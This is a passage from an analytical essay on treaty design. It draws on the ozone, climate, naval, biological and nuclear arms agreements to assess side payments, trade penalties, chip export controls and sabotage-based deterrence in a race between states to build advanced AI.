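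After the payments ended, China and India began national programmes to destroy HFC-23. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, but atmospheric measurements showed a rise. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, put emissions at 17,300 tons in 2019 and 14,000 tons in 2023. The 2023 figure was still five times the amount that countries reported for 2021. The credit scheme overpaid, but it required factories to document what they destroyed.

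### When a trade penalty works

Issue linkage means making a benefit or penalty in one field, such as trade, depend on conduct in another. A penalty can change an outsider's choice only if it exceeds the gain from free riding. The countries responsible for imposing the penalty must also prefer imposing it to doing nothing.

Both conditions depend on how many countries take part. In the treaty with 100 similar countries, an outsider saves 2.5 by not joining. Suppose each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.05. Four members can inflict a loss of only 0.2, which is too small to make anyone join. Once more than 50 countries are inside, the loss exceeds 2.5 and everyone else wants to join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches the similar theoretical conclusion that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game.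 This improves on a prisoner's dilemma, but the countries still have to get past the tipping point.

A threat to impose a tariff is more credible than a threat to impose an embargo. An embargo hurts buyers and sellers alike, and a government may drop it when its own firms complain. A small tariff raises revenue, and a large importer can use it to push foreign sellers to lower their prices. Countries may therefore gain from imposing a tariff, but this also gives them a motive to use the climate as an excuse for protecting their industries.

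In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content. He simulated fifteen regions with tariffs of up to 10 percent and target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide. Without a tariff, no club with a significant carbon price survived. Tariffs of a few percent brought most or all regions into clubs with low carbon prices, but even a 10 percent tariff did not secure full participation at $100.

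A higher carbon price takes a larger tariff to make a country join, as an invented example shows. If the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the carbon price, a country that would lose $1 billion a year by joining at $25 would lose $4 billion at $50 and $16 billion at $100. If it exports $100 billion of goods to the club, a 3 percent tariff costs it at most $3 billion, which is enough to make it join at $25 but not at $50. A 10 percent tariff costs it at most $10 billion, which is enough at $50 but not at $100.

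Nordhaus left out retaliation. If outsiders impose tariffs in return, members lose exports and the club may fall apart before it grows. Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider (2021) concluded in *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of Climate Coalitions* that when outsiders retaliate, sanctions work mainly for coalitions that are already large. A uniform tariff would also probably conflict with existing trade law, as Nordhaus acknowledged. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, however, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) found that a club using tariffs as a penalty could cut global emissions substantially, whereas taxes on the carbon in imports would do little.

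The European Union has chosen the milder policy. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism puts a charge on imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, based on the emissions from making them. The price is tied to the EU's carbon market, and any carbon price already paid abroad is deducted. A country can therefore refuse to adopt a climate policy and still face no charge on most of its exports, and a clean factory there pays little.

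The levy took effect in January 2026 after two years of reporting without charges. By late 2026 there was still little evidence of what a real penalty does, because importers do not have to buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. The charge also starts small, because the EU is withdrawing free permits from its own producers gradually until 2034. In the first year, importers of goods as clean as the EU's benchmark owe for only about 2.5 percent of the goods' emissions.

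Foreign governments have responded to the prospect of paying the levy. In 2025, Turkey passed a climate law that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. The levy probably encouraged both, because a country with its own carbon price keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU, but they had also begun planning their markets for other reasons. Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization. In August 2025, the United States obtained a promise that the European Commission would look for more flexibility in applying the levy, which suggests that a penalty is least effective against the trading partners most able to retaliate.

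### What AI powers could offer each other

Proposals to share the benefits of AI are side payments when recipients must show restraint in return. A leading country could offer a share of the profits, access to its models, or computing power to countries that agree not to build dangerous systems of their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

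Barrett's results suggest that such offers would work best with countries that have little to gain from racing. One or two leaders that greatly fear a new competitor could pay many smaller countries to stay out, as the rich countries paid the poor ones in the example. A country that mainly wants better medicine or more productive firms might accept access to good models instead of building its own, but one that wants an independent military capability would not.

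Payments between the leaders themselves would instead compensate the one that is ahead for accepting a truce. In the earlier race, with payoffs of 10 for winning and −10 for losing, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 6, and a laggard that agrees about the odds expects −6. If shared risk takes 2 from each, they expect 4 and −8. A truce worth 0 to both would leave the leader 4 worse off and the laggard 8 better off, so a payment of between 4 and 8 from the laggard to the leader would make both better off than racing. If China considered itself behind, it might have to offer Washington something valuable in another field, which would be hard to defend at home.

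The parties could also agree to share the prize. If the winner of a prize worth 100 keeps all of it, coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. If the winner gives 30 to the loser, the difference falls to 40, which reduces the reward for cutting corners. The same effect removed Tan's suicide region when the two states split the value of a safe AI equally.

A promise to share the gains from winning a race is weak because the winner pays only after it has won. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A court could enforce that commitment as a contract, but it could not enforce one against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The parties would have to share the gains earlier, while each could still hurt the other by withdrawing from the agreement.

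How easily a leader can withdraw a side payment depends heavily on its form. If the payment is access to a model that runs in the leader's own data centres, the leader can cut it off within minutes, so each day of access is an instalment. Chips that it has shipped abroad are much harder to recover. Once it has handed over a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't take them back, and the recipient may use them to catch up.

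Offers could also create the danger they are meant to remove. A fund that bought out dangerous AI projects would give governments a reason to start projects in order to sell them, as the HFC-23 credits gave factories a reason to produce more gas. Offering the same benefits to every country that stays below a limit, including those that never had a project, would avoid this but cost more, because most recipients would have held back anyway. Another way to give recipients a reason to preserve the agreement would be a share that grows with its success, like the share of sealskins.

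### Chip controls as a penalty or a lead

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such controls can be used to penalize a rival for racing or to keep it behind whether or not it races, but these two uses conflict.

Suppose that controls cost China 5 a year and that verified restraint would cost it 3. China gains 2 by agreeing to restraint if the United States lifts the controls in return, but loses 3 if the controls stay. The promise to lift them must therefore be believable. The United States may value its lead more than the agreement, which would give China good reason to expect the controls to stay.

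American policy has mostly looked like an attempt to keep a lead. A month before the 2022 rules, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States should maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, he asked for a quarter of the revenue but did not ask for any limit on Chinese AI. Whatever its merits, the bargain gave up some leverage over the pace of AI without obtaining any restraint in return.

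Controls may still help an agreement indirectly, by lengthening the response window in Gan's model and giving the leader more room for safety work. But the leader gains that room only if it uses its lead to slow down, and a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has little reason to wait.

The leverage from export controls also weakens over time. Controls give China a reason to make its own chips and to find methods that need fewer of them, and the United States can't threaten to withhold what China no longer needs. The United States also needs its allies to cooperate, because Dutch and Japanese companies make essential equipment, and those companies lose sales when they stop exporting it. The fur seal treaty worked partly because its members controlled the market that outsiders needed. It also continued to pay its members, whereas an alliance to restrict chips requires its members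 to give up revenue for as long as it lasts.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a harsher penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state close to an AI monopoly would threaten its rivals' survival, so those rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the great powers are already in roughly this situation. The attacks could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, and escalate to open cyberattacks and then the bombing of data centres. If each side knows that the other can and will sabotage its project, neither should try for a monopoly.

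Like a tariff, the threat works only if it outweighs the gain and the other side would rather carry it out than give way. Suppose that A's project costs A 5 and that success would bring A 20 and cost B 20. B can launch an attack that stops the project with a probability of 60 percent, but the attack also has a 20 percent chance of starting a war that costs each side 30. By attacking, B avoids an expected loss of 12 and takes on an expected loss of 6, so its threat is credible. If B notices the project with probability d, A can expect

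20(1 − 0.6d) − 5 − 6d = 15 − 18d.

A is deterred only if d is above 15/18, or about 83 percent. So B's spies have to be very good, even though B is certain to attack anything they find.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress if a better method can achieve the same result with less computing power, and that a breakthrough might come too quickly for rivals to react. A state that overestimates its rival's progress could also attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the largest projects need huge data centres and thousands of staff, which are hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence does not require perfect information.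 They focus on attempts to automate AI research completely, which they expect to leave visible traces. Their argument is stronger for projects that need a lot of computing power than for those that succeed through a new idea.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would work well enough. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that sabotage lacks the clarity that made nuclear deterrence effective, because states don't agree on what would justify an attack, and that the victim can rebuild. In the example, if A disperses its computers until an attack has a 25 percent chance of success, attacking reduces B's expected loss by only 5. This is less than B's expected loss from war, so its threat is no longer credible. Repeated attacks don't solve the problem because they also raise the risk of war, from 20 percent for one attack to 49 percent for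 three.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that protecting data centres would take years and that rivals would see it happening. They also see the range of possible attacks as an advantage, because a state could start with covert sabotage, which is much less risky than a missile strike. To limit escalation, they want states to make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and distinguish ordinary uses of AI from projects that threaten other states. Each of these steps makes accidental war less likely, but only if rivals believe them, and a warning about future attacks may look like preparation for an attack.

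The threat could also speed up the race it is meant to stop. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, protect its computers or finish before the other side is ready to attack. Secrecy would also undermine any agreement that depends on inspection. If the two sides agreed on a limit and let inspectors check it, B would be more likely to notice a forbidden project and less likely to attack a permitted one. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections for this purpose.

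## Ozone and climate agreements

Since the 1980s, governments have negotiated over two kinds of damage to the atmosphere they share. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases warm the climate. In both cases, each country can free ride on the others' cuts. Yet countries have almost stopped making the gases that destroy ozone, while greenhouse gas emissions were still rising in 2024.

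### How the Montreal Protocol works

About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The first version would have slowed the damage to the ozone layer without ending it, but the parties kept tightening the protocol.

| Year | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Rich countries halve their use of CFCs by 1998 |
| 1990 | Rich countries end it by 2000 and developing countries by 2010, with a fund to pay developing countries' costs |
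| 1992 | Rich countries end it by 1996 |
| 2007 | All countries give up HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, sooner than planned |
| 2016 | Countries cut HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate, by about 80 percent by 2047 |

The voting rules helped. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts in any gas the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds even the countries that voted against it, though in practice the parties have decided by consensus. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

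Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used little CFC per person got a ten-year grace period but had to reach the same end point as rich countries. The treaty limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 10 tons, imports 5 and exports 3 therefore consumes 12 tons. If the treaty limited only production, a country could close its factories and buy the same CFCs from a country outside the treaty. Economists call this shift of production to outsiders leakage.

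The Montreal Protocol bans members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Negotiators had hoped to include goods made using CFCs but not containing them, but experts found this impracticable. Barrett (2008) says in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the parties never had to impose the ban, because the threat alone changed what countries did. He thinks outsiders believed the threat because members would gain from carrying it out, since a ban would reduce leakage.

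The parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007.

India at first refused to join because it planned to make and use more CFCs. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the fund offered to help pay for the change. The two incentives work better together. Suppose joining costs a country 5 and staying out costs it 3 in lost trade. The trade ban alone won't bring it in, and a payment alone would have to exceed 5. With the ban in place, a payment of just over 2 is enough. India's decision doesn't show which incentive mattered more, but the ban had been in the treaty since 1987, and India didn't join until it was offered money as well.

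### What happened to the ozone layer

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

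The Antarctic ozone hole may recover later than expected. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s as the current estimate. One reason for the possible delay is an exemption for ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of this material would escape, but *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these emissions are now delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) estimates that such emissions and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

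The ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years. Unusual weather caused the difference. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting material as in 2000.

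The 2016 Kigali Amendment extends the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, which warm the climate but don't harm ozone. Full compliance would avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. However, funding may be falling. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the budget of the treaty's fund for 2024–2026 as a record $965 million. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, which would be 28 percent less.

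### The unexpected CFC-11

Countries report their own production, so an illegal factory's output goes unreported if the government doesn't know about the factory. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tons, or 25 percent, after 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

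Air measurements showed that the concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which placed the source in the north, and samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces that said they used the gas. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few measuring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

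China inspected foam factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, world emissions were about 18,000 tons a year below their 2014–2018 average.

Detection therefore took five or six years, and emissions fell soon afterwards. This is encouraging, but the companies responsible were evading a government that had promised to stop them. A government that had ordered the production itself might have been slower to end it. Detection also doesn't always lead to a remedy, as the unreported HFC-23 emissions show.

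### Kyoto's targets and its penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels during 2008–2012. It set no limits for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but exempted developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

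The American exit also weakened the treaty for those that stayed. Canada and Japan, worried about leakage, demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. Russia's cap equaled its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 it was emitting 29 percent less than that because its economy had collapsed. It could sell the difference, so a buyer could meet its target without anyone cutting emissions.

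A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tons had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next cap, so a country that would otherwise have accepted 500 tons could insist on 630, subtract the 130-ton penalty, and still emit 500. Barrett calls this a phantom penalty. A country could also exceed the next cap and carry the penalty forward again, and the penalty wasn't legally binding.

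Other parties could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. But suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits, and suspending a large buyer would lower it. Either way, some countries that had kept their promises would lose money, which gave them a reason to oppose the penalty.

For contrast, Barrett describes the dispute over the tariffs the United States put on steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the tariffs and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU planned tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. The injured party could impose this penalty itself, and the penalty would harm only the violator. Such a penalty is harder to find for a climate treaty, because one country's emissions harm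 everyone and no single victim has much reason to take on the burden of punishing that country.

*Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation*, by Mason, Polasky and Tarui (2016), proposes a punishment much like Barrett's Getting Even strategy, in which a violator emits very little for a time while the others emit more. This works only for some costs and discount factors. Surprisingly, very patient countries may be unable to sustain the agreement, and an agreement that fails at low concentrations of greenhouse gases may become possible at high ones. Like Kyoto's, the scheme depends on the violator punishing itself, but here the other countries can credibly threaten a violator that refuses.

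Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 percent above it. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could penalize it for missing its target.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries still bound by Kyoto caps in 2008–2012 had complied, although Mason and colleagues write that many countries exceeded their caps. Nine of the 36 had emitted too much at home and bought permits or credits to cover the excess. Much of the compliance required little effort.

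### Paris and the gap between pledges and goals

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each country chooses for itself. Nearly every country joined. The common aim is to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. Countries report on their progress, review one another's, and make new pledges every five years. A country that breaks its pledge faces no penalty beyond criticism.

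Barrett complains that joining the Paris Agreement required governments to change very little. In 2015, shortly before signing, India announced plans to double its coal production, and the rest of the world did almost nothing in response. He says other countries should have offered to pay the extra cost of a cleaner source of energy and threatened a penalty if India refused, as they had done with CFCs.

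In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* calculated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried out all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. The previous year's estimates were 2.6 to 2.8°C and 3.1°C, but changes in method accounted for about 0.1°C of the improvement. Pledges for 2035 would cut emissions by about 15 percent from 2019 levels. Limiting warming to 2°C would require a 35 percent cut, and limiting it to 1.5°C a 55 percent cut. By the end of September 2025, more than seven months after the deadline for new pledges, fewer than a third of the parties had announced one with a 2035 target. That number had roughly doubled by the end of the UN climate summit in November.

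The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, on which both Kyoto and Paris rest. The UN Environment Programme expected the second withdrawal to cancel about another 0.1°C of the apparent progress. The agreement did not restrict trade with countries that left, and the other parties had no agreed way to respond.

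### Better treaty or easier problem?

Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its design. Countries that stayed out of it lost trade and aid, while those that stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol lost nothing. He accepts that ozone was the easier problem. Ozone loss harms every country and causes deaths from skin cancer, while gradual warming benefits some countries and harms others. CFC makers were also well placed to sell the replacements.

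The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on this difference between the problems. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he compares what each treaty was worth to the United States, using an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency for ozone and one by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Policy | US benefit | US cost | Net |
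|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same ozone cuts by the United States alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. In Barrett's model of treaties, its own benefit b was greater than its cost c, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Kyoto would have cost it 27 times what it gained. The ozone result is hard to overturn, because even a benefit sixty times smaller would have exceeded the cost of acting alone. The climate result is less secure, because later research has found much greater damage from warming.

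Sunstein's explanation fits the United States' decision to ban most CFC spray cans in 1978, before the treaty and without waiting for other countries. The table also shows that $2,212 billion of the American gain depended on other countries cutting CFCs too, so the United States had good reason to want a treaty that included them. But American gains don't explain why India joined.

The price of substitutes is harder to separate from the treaty. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, was no longer earning much from them and had researched replacements. It supported international limits in 1986, a year before the signing. Yet Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the Environmental Protection Agency, remembers industry opposition until the treaty was signed. At a meeting on alternatives in Montreal before the signing, companies disclosed almost nothing. Once they knew limits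 were coming, they found they could do much more than they had expected. If he is right, the treaty was partly responsible for the cheap substitutes that now seem to explain its success.

The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, a pesticide. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 covering more than a third of its baseline use, and kept smaller ones until 2016. The trade rules, voting rules and parties were the same as for CFCs, so the lack of substitutes is the most likely reason for the delay. Use still fell, which suggests the treaty can work, though more slowly, when substitutes are poor.

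HFCs harm the climate, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol control them with the same methods they use for ozone-depleting substances. The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, with support from chemical companies, although American governments had twice backed out of broader climate agreements. This is evidence that a climate agreement can attract the United States. It doesn't prove that treaty design was the reason, because American firms sell substitutes for HFCs, which may also explain the support.

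Jessica Green, a political scientist, objects to both explanations. She thinks oil, gas and coal companies have blocked climate policy at home, and that free riding between countries is secondary. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reviewed the evidence in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) and found little direct support for the free-riding explanation. They also found that milder versions of it often predict the same behaviour as explanations based on domestic conflict. A government that refuses to act may fear that others will free ride, or it may be protecting its coal miners. Andersen's story suggests that free riding and domestic conflict can interact, since the treaty changed what was profitable for the companies that had opposed it.

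The ozone treaty's design and its circumstances both seem to have mattered, but for different countries. The United States led because it had enough to gain from cutting CFCs, and the trade ban and fund then gave poorer countries reasons to follow. The ozone case doesn't show that a trade ban could have made the United States accept a climate treaty on which it expected to lose $313 billion. A ban severe enough to do that might have started a trade war instead.

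### Paris as a process

Robert Keohane and David Victor defended a gradual approach in *Cooperation and Discord in Global Climate Policy* (2016). They agree that solving climate change takes deep cooperation, in which countries take costly steps because others do too, and that governments were offering much less. But they think many small, partial efforts can build confidence and show which policies work, which may later make governments willing to accept larger emissions cuts. Early buyers of clean technology also lower its cost for everyone else. If a clean power station costs 5 more than a coal one, a country that gains 2 from using it won't build it. Once experience has cut the extra cost to 1, the country will build it without a treaty.

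Nathaniel Keohane, president of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, made a similar case around 2021. He thought the agreement was only then reaching the stage where countries would have to meet their targets publicly. In 2015, the UN Environment Programme estimated warming of 3 to 3.5°C. Expected warming has fallen since then, which is at least consistent with this defence.

It is unclear how much of the improvement the Paris Agreement caused. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, but most of the fall came before the agreement, with help from German subsidies and Chinese factories, neither of which depended on it. The agreement may have encouraged investors to expect more demand, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

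There is also evidence against relying on pledges to build trust. After a conference in Toronto in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut emissions by 20 percent by 2005, and none did. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same, then dropped the idea when they refused. Before Kyoto, Europe offered a 15 percent cut on similar terms and settled for 8 percent.

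Barrett and Dannenberg tested review by adding it to their game with chips and an uncertain threshold. Players who knew that others would review their pledges set a higher group target and promised more, but they contributed barely more than players without a review. This suggests that criticism alone has little effect on free riding, though a short game can't test the part of the defence that relies on technology getting cheaper over decades.

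Barrett would keep the Paris Agreement and add narrower agreements for single industries or gases, each with its own means of enforcement. He isn't sure that even these would be enough.

### What carries over to an AI race

An AI agreement could begin with fewer parties than either atmospheric treaty needed. Nearly 200 countries use refrigerators and burn fuel, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI. The US and Chinese governments could therefore slow most of the dangerous work. If advanced AI became cheaper to build, more countries would, like India, have plans to expand and an interest in being paid to stop.

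AI looks more like coal than like CFCs because it has no full substitute yet. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but nobody yet knows how to build a safer kind of AI that offers all the profits and military uses of the dangerous kind. Narrower systems can do some of the same work. Andersen's experience suggests this could change, since developers may search harder for safe alternatives once they expect limits. Like DuPont, the leading AI companies may also be able to profit from rules that their rivals would find harder to meet. That could win their support for an agreement but make smaller developers suspicious of it.

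Secret AI work is much harder to detect than CFC production. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where scientists can measure it without permission from the country that released it. A training run releases nothing comparable, so outsiders need access or records to detect one. Even with atmospheric measurements, the CFC-11 case took years to resolve.

Ozone and climate differ from AI most in the value of being first. A factory that made illegal CFC-11 earned some money, but it couldn't gain a lead that would stop others from responding. The ozone parties could therefore begin with modest cuts, tighten them over twenty years and survive violations that took five or six years to detect. In climate policy, being first can help everyone, because a country that leads in solar panels makes it cheaper for others to cut emissions too. In AI, the lead may come from the dangerous activity. A trade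 ban that took 3 a year from an outsider for ten years would take at most 30 in total, which wouldn't deter a state that saw an even chance of a decisive lead worth 100.

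## Arms control agreements

Military rivals have agreed to arms limits many times in the past century, even though a state that cheats on a treaty may win a war. The results range from scrapped fleets to a secret germ weapons programme.

### Battleships and what replaced them

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battleships, and Japan's navy took nearly a third of its government's budget. That November the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming 66 ships that the three countries should scrap, many of them still under construction. The Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922, kept most of his plan and capped each navy's total tonnage.

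| | Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The five also agreed to build almost no capital ships for ten years and none above 35,000 tons.

Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American total but got 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew Japan would settle for that. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications to most of their possessions in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan. Japan also avoided a building race with a much richer country. Britain, deep in debt after the First World War, kept level with a rival that could have outbuilt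 it, and the United States drew level with Britain without paying for the extra ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Countries hardly needed them to count each other's battleships, which took years to build in large shipyards and were hard to hide. Weight was harder to check, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers were at least 1,000 tons over the limit.

The competition then moved to cruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a navy could have, so all five signatories built cruisers of about that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a cap, and another in 1930 set one for the three largest navies. The 1922 treaty also allowed navies to turn some half-built capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl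 Harbor.

In 1934 Japan demanded naval parity with Britain and the United States, and they refused. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired at the end of 1936, almost fifteen years after it was signed. Within a year of the treaty's end, Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the treaty's limit for a battleship.

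### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It allows any quantity that a peaceful purpose justifies, so there is no fixed limit to check. It also created no body to carry out inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It stood to gain if the ban discouraged countries that couldn't afford a nuclear arsenal from developing biological weapons instead. The Soviet Union signed too, and then expanded its programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an agency disguised as a civilian drug business, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.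 Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. If Soviet leaders believed this too, their cheating was partly a result of the security dilemma, and mutual inspections might have removed one of their reasons for it.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Western governments had learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain. The detection lag was more than fifteen years, over twice the longest lag at which restraint held in the repeated-game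 example.

The United States could tolerate such a weak treaty because a biological attack would not have disabled its nuclear missiles. In 2001, after six years of talks, it rejected draft inspection rules, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar fear. The convention is still in force, with nearly 190 members, although it has not restrained all of them.

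### Silos from above

In 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on both superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused because it was behind, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The Soviets then built quickly, and during the talks that began in 1969 their land-based intercontinental missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States stayed at the 1,054 it had reached by 1967.

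The SALT I agreement of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles. It also allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. Each side checked the other with "national technical means", mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide launchers from them. This method suited silos, which are large and can't move. The agreement had no procedure for dealing with a violation. It ran for five years, and in 1977 both governments said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated a successor.

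SALT I did not limit bombers or warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore fit missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile can send to different targets. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* reports that the two countries added 12,000 warheads over the next decade.

Putting several warheads on each missile harmed stability more than the totals suggest, because it gave each side a reason to strike first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker must use two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 50 silos and has none left. With three warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 silos by firing 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve.

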